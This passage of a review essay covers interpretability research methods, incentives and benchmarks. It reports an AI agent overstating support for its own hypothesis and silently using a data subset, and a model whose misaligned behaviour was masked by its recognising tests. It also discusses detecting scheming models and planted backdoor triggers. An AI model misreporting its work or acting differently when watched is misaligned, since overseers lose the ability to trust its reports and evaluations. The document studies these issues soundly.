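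This is probably the most practical way out of the disagreement over purposes, but it has limits. The credit example from Shanklin and colleagues showed that even a fairly specific purpose can leave several reasonable measures. Results for different purposes also can't be added together, so a field could get better at finding planted triggers but no better at helping loan applicants. A method can also be useful for reasons nobody understands, which would not satisfy someone who wants to know what the network is doing.

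Freiesleben and König anticipated the objection that science is worth doing for its own sake, and answered that without an accepted definition of interpretability, only a purpose connects an explanation to the real world. Olah and colleagues would presumably say that a correct prediction about an edited circuit connects it just as well. Researchers who study how deep learning works have a similar dispute. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that much of this work explains curious phenomena one at a time, with little evidence that these phenomena occur in real applications.

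### Research without a scoreboard

In 2025 Zach Furman argued that interpretability researchers had inherited weak statistics and loose reasoning from the rest of machine learning. People who build more capable models can get away with these habits because they can soon find out from a public benchmark whether an idea works, but interpretability had no such benchmark. In Furman's view, saliency maps, the study of individual neurons and sparse autoencoders had each attracted great excitement, then stalled when later work found that many of the insights were noise, easy to fake or true only in selected cases. Furman thought this could even amount to negative progress, since researchers spent their time disproving earlier results.

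Like Olah and colleagues, Furman took the natural sciences as a model, but drew the stricter lesson that researchers should ask, before publishing, how they might be fooling themselves and which concrete test would reveal it. Furman admitted that the summary of the field's history was perhaps a bit harsh, and that sparse autoencoders might still prove useful.

A researcher who helped create InterpBench replied that researchers could build networks with known answers and check whether their methods recover them. Furman agreed that this was valuable but argued that researchers can't be sure which algorithm a realistically trained network has learned, while a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may be unrealistic. Furman didn't think the problem was insoluble, but thought nobody could trust such a benchmark enough to pursue higher scores on it at the expense of other checks. The InterpBench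 networks, for example, had unusually small gradients, which may have put some methods at an unfair disadvantage.

Another commenter thought the whole discussion missed the point because interpretability was not answering any important question. According to the commenter, safety researchers mainly want to know whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. The commenter argued that scheming was not the main danger from AI, that detecting it did not require interpretability, and that partial progress was impossible because one either knows whether a model is scheming or doesn't. As a result, the commenter said, people settled for explanations that predict a model's behaviour, even though they could observe that behaviour by running the model.

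The claim about partial progress is mistaken. Even if each verdict is yes or no, researchers can test a method on a hundred models, half of them trained to hide an aim, and count how many it gets right. Running a model is also a poor substitute for explaining it when the worry is about situations nobody has thought to try. The commenter had a stronger argument in complaining that researchers had replaced the question they cared about with one that was easier to score.

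## Incentives that favoured striking demonstrations

Researchers may have had practical reasons to settle for evidence that was easy to produce. A striking picture could win a paper readers, while a shared test might show that somebody else's method worked better. Critics who blame the lack of comparable measures on such incentives are making four separate claims:

1. Researchers choose the metrics for their own papers. Counts of published papers support this.
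2. They choose metrics that flatter their methods. The evidence is mainly testimony.
3. Hand-picked examples persuade readers and reviewers. A few experiments have tested how much pictures help people, but not how they affect reviewers.
4. Replications, negative results and benchmarks earn less credit than new methods. This is again mostly testimony, much of it about machine learning in general.

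### Choosing the metric

In 2023 Stephen Casper complained that interpretability papers normally introduced their own evaluations, which let researchers choose ones that made their technique look good. Miller and colleagues' comparison of circuit papers and Nauta and colleagues' review of conference papers both provide solid evidence that the evaluations differed. Most papers in the latter review that introduced a method and evaluated it quantitatively covered only one or two of the twelve qualities it listed.

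Casper also pointed to researchers who built a tool to minimise a quantity and then judged the tool by that same quantity. Two papers, from 2019 and 2020, made "persuadability" a formal criterion for explanations, and one of them defined it as how satisfying or comprehensible people found an explanation. Casper admitted that a 2021 study of ways to group neurons had a milder fault, because it relied solely on proxy measures.

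It is much harder to show that researchers chose metrics because they made their results look good, since readers can't see which metrics a team tried and dropped. One could test this directly by rescoring published methods on metrics their inventors didn't choose and checking whether they did worse on average. Without such a test, the claim rests on testimony, such as Freiesleben and König's remark about benchmarks as advertising space, or Buck Shlegeris's guess that causal scrubbing wasn't widely adopted partly because it makes explanations look bad. There are also counterexamples, such as the worst-case test that Wang and colleagues published even though their own indirect-object circuit did badly on it.

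Flattering results can also arise without any intention to flatter. Suppose a new saliency method is no better than four rivals, and ten metrics each rank the five methods independently and at random. The chance that the new method comes first on at least one metric is

1 − (4/5)^10 = 0.89.

If all ten metrics agreed perfectly, the chance would be 0.20. Real metrics fall in between, and the weak correlations between saliency metrics suggest that researchers had many opportunities to find a favourable metric by luck. Someone who tried several could sincerely conclude that the favourable one was the most sensible.

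### Hand-picked examples

Psychologists call the open choices in how a study is run and analysed "researcher degrees of freedom". Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that judging pictures by eye adds more of these choices. A vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful, and researchers may unknowingly pick examples that exaggerate an effect. Their explanation is mostly about researchers fooling themselves and says little about career rewards.

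In a 2017 study, saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of how a model would answer questions about images. In a 2020 study, the maps helped people only slightly.

Leavitt and Morcos thought that neurons with neat descriptions had a similar appeal. In 2017 researchers found a single neuron in a text-predicting network that tracked whether a passage was favourable or unfavourable. Two years later another team ablated this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network still detected sentiment almost as well, so the neuron probably wasn't how the network judged sentiment, even though it tracked it.

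Ablation also has a weakness, because it removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to one class. Discouraging such neurons did little harm to accuracy, and it made some networks more accurate.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". It cited a dozen works in which certain methods did well on only a fraction of examples, but did not count how many of the works it reviewed had hand-picked their cases. The survey does not independently confirm the complaints Casper made a year later, because Casper co-wrote it. The papers in the conference review that offered only anecdotal evidence don't show how common cherry-picking was either, because an example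 can be anecdotal without being hand-picked.

Räuker and colleagues wanted researchers to test their own methods on neurons or tasks chosen at random or by someone trying to make the method fail, and to say plainly when a method worked only in limited cases.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared neurons that researchers had singled out as especially interpretable with randomly chosen ones. They showed ten people images that strongly activated a neuron in an image classifier (strictly a feature map, which is one neuron repeated across the image). The participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18 after seeing synthetic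 images and p = 0.59 after seeing photographs).

This is some evidence against a large effect of cherry-picking, but ten people are too few to rule out a moderate one. The task was also easy by design, since the new photographs were among those with the most extreme activations. Participants who had seen photographs were right 92% of the time, which left little room for them to do better on hand-picked neurons.

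The vivid synthetic images produced by feature visualisation had attracted much attention, but in the experiment they were less informative than ordinary photographs. People who had seen the synthetic images were right only 82% of the time. Researchers had been making such images since 2009, but according to Borowski and colleagues, nobody had measured how well they helped people predict activations in a network's intermediate layers.

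None of these studies tested reviewers. A better experiment would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with hand-picked examples and one with random examples, and compare the scores they give each.

### Credit for checking other people's work

Lan and colleagues argue that researchers with deadlines for novel papers gain little prestige from checking small parts of existing ones. Others have made similar criticisms of machine learning as a whole. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field publishes almost exclusively positive results, which biases the literature and creates bad incentives. *Distilling Information from a Flood* (2018) warns that conferences may reject studies that combine earlier results because they lack novelty. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers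 ask themselves whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. By that standard, a paper that reports one simple improvement and two failures should rank above one that gets the same improvement from three ideas without testing them separately.

Of the 361 papers Nauta and colleagues kept, only 49 (14%) applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. This is the closest thing to a count for interpretability. The number of such papers rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. One would expect a low share if evaluation earned little credit, but without knowing how many such papers conferences rejected, it is impossible to tell whether reviewers discouraged this work or few people wanted to do it.

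Even if machine learning as a whole undervalued checking, that would not by itself explain why interpretability lacked a shared measure, because image classification had the same problem and still had ImageNet. The difference was probably that an ambitious researcher in image classification had to beat a public score, whereas one in interpretability could get noticed with an impressive example. If so, the incentives helped to prolong the lack of a shared measure but did not create it.

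### Blogs, conferences and reviewers

There is little direct evidence of how reviewers treated interpretability papers, and they often had no say over work in mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023 researchers shared most of this work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community opposed publication because they feared it would advance dangerous capabilities. Conference reviewing therefore can't explain most of this branch's early habits, although blog readers may have favoured striking demonstrations just as much.

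Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability and that students were eager to work on it, so researchers who had long studied language models began to adopt the label. The money and interest rewarded work on the topic, but did not necessarily reward weak standards of evidence.

Checks may also have been missing because researchers did not know about earlier work. Computational linguists had held a workshop on interpreting language models since 2018, and by 2019 some of them were criticising probes for lacking proper baselines. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside that field and did not know its literature. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the workshop, complained that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work.

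When work was peer reviewed, the reviewers had little time. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, point out that real quality control would mean checking that a paper's results can be reproduced, which nobody can do in a few hours. They think we can realistically expect reviewers only to reject obviously flawed methods and draw attention to useful ideas. Outside interpretability, reviewers have also made well-known mistakes about which papers mattered. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) cites NeurIPS's rejection of the paper on knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small model to imitate a larger one.

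### Rerunning thirty studies

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested how much a reader can miss without running the code. They built MechEvalAgent, a tool based on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and gave it 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research. Ten were published projects by human researchers. An AI agent produced the other 20 by trying to replicate ten known results, including the indirect-object circuit, and investigating ten open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

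The tool ran the code and worked through a checklist. It checked whether the conclusions matched the results, whether the results could be reproduced and whether the findings held for another model or new data. Three of the study's authors used the same checklist, with one assigned to each project. They spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours on projects by human researchers.

The human evaluators found 87 issues. The tool found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. Of the 138 issues that either side found, the humans caught 63% and the tool 86%. The comparison favours the tool somewhat, because it checked every project three times and recorded a failure if any of the three checks failed. Some disagreements were about definitions. For example, the tool and the humans seldom agreed on whether code was redundant.

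One published project reported testing how well its method withstood attacks, but its repository did not contain the code for those tests. When the AI agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit, it declared its hypothesis strongly supported even though its circuit had scored −4.2% of the model's performance.

The study shows that careful people can spend hours on a project, with the code in front of them, and still miss problems that running the code more thoroughly would reveal. Conference reviewers, who have less time and often don't run code, would probably miss more. Their workload has also grown, as submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025.

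Bai and colleagues' results reveal very little about motives. The evaluators who missed the 51 issues were not conference reviewers, and two-thirds of the research came from an AI agent with no career to advance. That research passed about 75% of the checks, compared with 79% for the published projects, so faults like these can occur without career incentives. In one case, the agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without disclosing it, which made the result look worse (0.66, compared with 0.72 on the full dataset). The study also did not test any other field, so it can't show whether interpretability is unusually careless.

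### Explanations that need no bad incentive

Researchers may have shown so few cases because each one took so much work. Räuker and colleagues note that experts sometimes needed many hours of careful work to explain networks, or parts of them, that performed very simple tasks. If one circuit took a specialist a month, testing a method on 30 randomly chosen behaviours would take two and a half years. Researchers with limited time would sensibly start with a behaviour they had some hope of explaining.

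The small size of the field is a less convincing explanation. It fits the earliest years, since the conference review included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. But by 2023 one database listed 5,199 interpretability papers, so there were enough people to build shared tests for at least the most popular methods. Mechanistic interpretability was only part of that total, and it may well have had too few people to build such tests.

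Free exploration also had value. Lan and colleagues, who now want stricter standards, think it was good for the field to start off flexible while nobody knew what a good experiment looked like. Räuker and colleagues also want exploratory work to continue. They explain the lack of widely accepted benchmarks by pointing to methods' differing goals and the speed at which new methods appeared, and don't mention incentives.

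These explanations account well for the lack of a shared benchmark, which would take a lot of work to build, but not for the lack of easy checks, such as stating how one chose the examples. Researchers may have left these checks out because of incentives, out of habit, or because they didn't know the checks existed.

### Proposals for stricter checking

Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses. Finding some neurons that respond to curves proves little about how a network works. A stronger hypothesis would predict that ablating those neurons reduces accuracy on round objects, and that the most selective neurons matter most. Researchers would also compare the individual neurons with directions that span several neurons and represent curves. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic studies now come closer to this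 standard but still lack stable units to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

Lan and colleagues propose to change how researchers check each other's work. The dispute over how a network combines shuffles is their main example of what goes wrong without an agreed procedure. Their proposal has three parts:

- Continuous public review. On a shared platform, researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a single graph at any time, including results too small for a paper.
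- Shared guidelines. Users would turn lessons from these discussions into minimum requirements and revise them as evidence accumulated. To prevent cherry-picking, for example, a guideline might require tests on random data and a report of the failures.
- Records of what each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the platform would flag every claim that relied on it.

One example of an audit uses an invented study of a model that detects signs of a heart attack in short descriptions of patients. The auditors can reproduce the study's headline results, but it measures each component's effect only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they recalculate the effects as logit differences, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors conclude that doctors can't yet rely on the study.

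To reward such work, the platform would give researchers public portfolios of their reviews, replications and partial results, much as programmers can show employers their contributions to shared code. Lan and colleagues also point to precedents in other sciences. In 2001, for example, biologists set out the minimum information that reports of microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, should include.

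They answer five objections:

- Practical success is enough. They reply that somebody still has to define success and check that the test resembles real use.
- Standards would stifle creativity. They would keep the guidelines minimal and drop any that proved arbitrary.
- Good guidelines are too hard to write. They don't think a guideline has to set one threshold for every case. If researchers can't carry out a check, they can report greater uncertainty.
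- It is too early. They want to begin with drafts, because a larger and more varied field would be harder to organise later.
- Techniques change too quickly. They expect general approaches such as activation patching to last.

The replies about timing are persuasive, since a draft guideline takes little effort to write and researchers can revise it. The promise to keep guidelines minimal is more of a problem for comparability, because two teams could meet every reporting requirement and still use different metrics. Lan and colleagues partly address this by proposing that every team eventually describe its circuits, interventions and scores in one common format.

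The platform would also need volunteers before employers would value its portfolios, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. The lack of credit they want to correct could therefore stop the platform from getting started. A track for refutations and critiques at existing conferences might avoid that problem, since researchers already get credit for conference papers.

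## What shared benchmarks changed and what they left incomparable

From 2023 onwards, several teams built benchmarks that score competing interpretability methods on the same models and tasks. These benchmarks test the proposed causes, because each team had to overcome or work around the obstacles that had supposedly prevented comparison.

### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues got around the lack of ground truth by planting faults in an ordinary image classifier. To create one fault, they pasted a smiley emoji onto one training image in 3,000, labelled those images "bullfrog" and trained the network a little longer. It then classified 95.8% of new images with the emoji as bullfrogs, whatever else they showed.

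Four of the 12 triggers were small pictures like the emoji. Four were visual styles, such as elephant skin, that changed the look of the whole image. The last four were objects that happened to appear in photographs. For example, the model classified photographs containing a fork as cicadas about 31% of the time.

The researchers then ran nine methods that synthesise images to show what would make a network give a certain answer. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even the best methods averaged below 50% correct, and none worked for the visual styles. Images that strongly activated neurons inside the network helped less than images that activated the output neuron for the wrong answer. People who saw images from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically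 significant margin.

The test counted a set of images as a good explanation if it led people to the planted cause, such as an emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Nobody needed to know which neurons produced that answer, so ground truth about the network's behaviour could replace the missing ground truth about its workings. The test also defined the explanation's purpose as helping people find a fault, but it didn't establish whether an explanation that does this is faithful to the network's internal steps.

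The four small pictures also let the researchers score saliency maps, because they knew exactly where the trigger was in the image. Most of the 16 tools they tried struggled to beat an edge detector at highlighting it.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that 12 triggers and one multiple-choice format are a narrow basis for judging a method, and that real faults may be harder to find because networks learn planted ones unusually strongly. The best methods included two introduced in the same paper and an older one that Casper had helped invent. Freiesleben and König had complained about researchers who win on benchmarks of their own making. Here, though, other researchers can download the benchmark and try to do better.

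### What RAVEL and SAEBench hold fixed

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with a fixed set of facts and prompts. It tests whether a method can find the part of a language model's activations that carries one fact about a thing and nothing else. It includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country and language, and 150 prompt templates about them, already divided into training and test sets.

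Suppose a method claims to have found where a model represents a city's continent. A program copies that part of the activations from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The score is

(share of cases where the chosen attribute changes as intended + share of cases where the other attributes stay the same) ÷ 2.

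A method that changes nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, so the baseline is an average of 0.5. Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B, including probes and sparse autoencoders. Their new version of distributed alignment search did best. This technique learns which directions in the activations to swap by adjusting them until the swaps change the model's answers as intended. Nobody knows how fully the model separates a city's country from its continent, so a perfect score may be impossible.

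For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs on the same layers of the same two small language models, then scored them on eight metrics. Most earlier work had compared designs by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on such measures did not reliably bring gains on other metrics. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, which would have been hard to discover by comparing separate papers.

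SAEBench gave researchers the same metrics but did not ensure that those metrics were good. David Chanin, who had helped create it, later audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Both tests remove a few features and check whether this erases one concept and spares others. When the tests removed 500 features, scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, one of the tests gave worse autoencoders higher scores when it removed many features.

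The remaining tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, with different random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. Someone who trained each variant only once would have reported an improvement that was mostly luck. The most reliable test of concepts used 113 datasets and an older version used only five, so some of the noise looks fixable.

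### MIB and its two tracks

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers more kinds of method than the others. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, chose two tasks that researchers had studied heavily and two that they had barely touched:

- indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John;
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer in the prompt;
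- ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

Four of the five models are ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth is a small model that the researchers trained to follow a known circuit, as in InterpBench. Not every model is tested on every task. GPT-2 small, for example, gets only 6% of the colour questions right, so it makes little sense to explain how it answers them.

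The benchmark pairs every example with a second input, called a counterfactual, whose activations replace the originals during patching. Every team therefore makes the same replacements, which removes one of the choices that had made circuit scores hard to compare. Researchers develop their methods on public examples and upload the results to a leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public examples.

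The first track compares methods for finding circuits. It starts from the usual faithfulness score f, which is 0 if a circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the intact one. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used this score for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help a model do a task, while others wanted every part that affects the task, including parts that work against the right answer. The benchmark gives each goal its own metric. If k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit, then

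- circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, where higher is better;
- circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best.

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. The benchmark estimates them by measuring f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a method can't benefit from reporting only the size at which it does best.

If a method's circuits score 1.5 at nearly every size, its CPR is about 1.5 and its CMD about 0.5. The CPR looks excellent and the CMD looks poor because the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. If a method recovers nothing until it includes half the connections and then improves in a straight line, its CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, so they make a useful null baseline. One weakness is that circuits with less than a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of the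 range, although those are the circuits a person might hope to understand.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did best on average on both metrics. On the indirect-object task in Qwen, one version had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the older technique without integrated gradients. But on the colour questions in Llama, the older technique did better, at 0.09 against 0.14. On the model with the known circuit, another version of the newer technique ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores.

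Circuits also scored better when the method that found them used counterfactual inputs rather than average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual inputs for scoring. Fixing the type of ablation used for scoring makes the scores comparable but doesn't show that the type chosen was the right one. The track also requires only a ranking of connections, not an explanation of what they do, so a circuit could get a perfect score without anyone understanding how it works.

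The second track deals with part of that gap. A researcher proposes an algorithm the model might be using and tries to find where the model represents one of the algorithm's steps. For example, the algorithm carries a one when adding 17 and 25 but not when adding 30 and 47. If a set of features represents whether a one is carried, copying those features from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This track also includes the city questions from RAVEL.

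The table gives some of the results, averaged over layers and types of counterfactual input. "Neurons" here means the individual numbers in a model's activations.

| Step or attribute | Model | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 75% | 66% | 64% |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | Gemma-2 2B | 77% | 63% | 51% |
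| Position of the right answer, easier science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 69% | 55% |
| Carried one | Llama-3.1 8B | 54% | 47% | 38% |
| Carried one | Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 33% | 32% |

Distributed alignment search usually scored highest, as expected, since it was the only method compared that learns its features from the proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoder features had a lower average score than plain neurons in all 16 comparisons between the two, by 1 to 14 percentage points. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders largely because they thought neurons were poor units for explaining a model, so this result was important, and the shared test made it hard to dismiss.

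This result does not show that sparse autoencoders are useless. People chose the tested concepts in advance, but sparse autoencoders are attractive partly because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. They also reproduce activations imperfectly, as Huang and colleagues point out, so swapping their features can disturb the model in other ways. The low scores for the carried one in addition are ambiguous too, because the models may not add by carrying.

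The builders of MIB had a stake in the outcome, as Casper's team did, because some of them had helped invent the leading methods in both tracks. Other researchers could soon try to beat those methods in a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered a total of eight methods in the first track. One team averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for the best baseline. A team that discarded connections with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD, so the best method depended on the metric.

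Only one team entered the second track. On the task of identifying which continent a city is in, the team raised the average score in Llama from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that the team's more flexible method, which scored 83%, could learn to compute a concept that the model never uses, so a higher score could mean a less faithful explanation. With so few entrants, it is too early to say whether people will keep using MIB, which is the last condition for a comparable measure.

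### Why saliency metrics had not produced a common scale

Saliency research had shared metrics much earlier, including ROAR and the text benchmark ERASER, but none became a common standard. Casper and colleagues list eight kinds of test that earlier researchers had used on saliency tools. These included having people judge the maps, retraining the network, and using artificial images or deliberately faulty models.

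By 2024, researchers interpreting language models could study the same open models and download sparse autoencoders that others had trained on them. Shared software made it easier to run many methods, and public leaderboards were easy to host. The interviewer Robert Wiblin describes mechanistic interpretability as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. MIB alone had 23 authors. Researchers also had several competing methods for each goal, such as finding circuits or training sparse autoencoders.

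Nobody has tested which of these changes mattered, so any explanation is an inference from the timing. The first three can't be enough alone, because saliency research had them too. It had open image classifiers, thousands of researchers publishing papers, and a single software library from which Casper's team took all 16 of its saliency tools.

A shared goal is the more convincing explanation for why circuit-finding methods have been easier to compare than saliency methods. Most circuit-finding methods rank connections by how much patching them would change the output, so a patching test checks those rankings. Saliency methods score every pixel, but their inventors never agreed on what the score should predict. Patching also has a technical advantage, because it inserts activations that the network produces on some input, while deleting pixels can create images unlike anything the network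 has seen. Even so, circuit researchers did not fully agree on a goal, which is why MIB needed two metrics.

### What the scores still cannot compare

Each benchmark ranks methods that produce the same kind of output. A CMD of 0.02, a RAVEL score of 0.75 and the share of people who identify a planted trigger have no common scale, so none of these benchmarks can show whether research on circuits has advanced faster than research on sparse autoencoders.

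*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge. It points out that researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reproduce activations, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to or subtracted from a model's activations) by how far they change behaviour. Yet people can use all three for the same purpose, to influence what a model does. The review also lists hand-picked examples, missing baselines and explanations that persuade people without being faithful, all problems that critics had raised years earlier.

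In their review, Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on five qualities: whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, how stable its findings are, whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They class MIB, RAVEL and SAEBench as tests of the fourth quality. The proposal would make gaps in a paper's evidence easier to see, but it doesn't yet provide a common scale, because it offers several example metrics for each quality and two teams could choose different ones. Its formula for whether a circuit is sufficient also omits MIB's correction for the fully ablated model, so the same circuit could get different scores from the two formulas.

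*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, published in May 2026, rates four families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether the findings are reproducible, and whether they predict behaviour in new situations.

| Family | Can be proved wrong | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which use concepts labelled by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
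| Attribution, which includes saliency maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four clearly meets all three criteria. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the flat "no" for whether attribution can be proved wrong seems too harsh, since many saliency maps have failed randomisation tests. The rating for sparse autoencoders has more support, because the paper cites a case where a feature associated with refusing requests was found in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

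MIB is also limited by its models and tasks. Its largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, is far smaller than the most capable systems, and some tasks are as simple as naming the colour of a box. Mueller and colleagues note that GPT-2 small may work in a qualitatively different way from larger models, and that some methods became too slow or needed too much memory as models grew. Improving CMD from 0.03 to 0.02 is progress on the benchmark, but not evidence that anyone understands a frontier model better. Outside researchers can't run the same test on most frontier models, because patching requires access to a model's activations, which they don't have.

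### Practical tasks as a measure of progress

At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed how it measured progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team would judge its work by "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a larger goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would give the researchers reason to believe they were closer to that goal.

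*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a team that spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reproduced activations with few active features. Some designs did better, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. The team learned far more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false.

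In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December, Nanda (2025) took the main example of the new approach from Anthropic and used it to argue that simple techniques can beat complex ones. In tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The result was clearly useful to the people testing the model, but the 8% is harder to interpret as a measurement, because subtracting the vector might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour as well as revealing it.

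One advantage of practical tasks over MIB and SAEBench is that researchers can use them to compare different kinds of methods. If a circuit, a sparse autoencoder and a steering vector can all help stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, researchers can rank them by how well they do it, alongside methods that have nothing to do with interpretability.

Critics worried about what the scores would reward. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but invokes Goodhart's law, warning that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the less reliably it may measure progress towards the goal it represents. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and task success, because researchers will end up optimising for the score. This danger is real, but metrics meant to track understanding can mislead researchers in the same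 way, as the tanh penalty had shown.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defended the older ambition of fully understanding networks, writing that this work had made plenty of progress towards simpler circuits that pass rigorous tests of faithfulness. Another response, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, held that both sides were partly right but had each missed something. A commenter under the original post objected that major discoveries seldom come from people who must explain in advance how their work will pay off, citing Newton and Darwin. Others replied that most progress is incremental.

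One supporter quoted Kuhn's remark that a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners regard as acute. That would require researchers to agree on the problems, whereas Google DeepMind advises choosing a proxy task for each project. If every team follows this advice, each may get a trustworthy answer about its own work, but readers still cannot compare the teams' progress.
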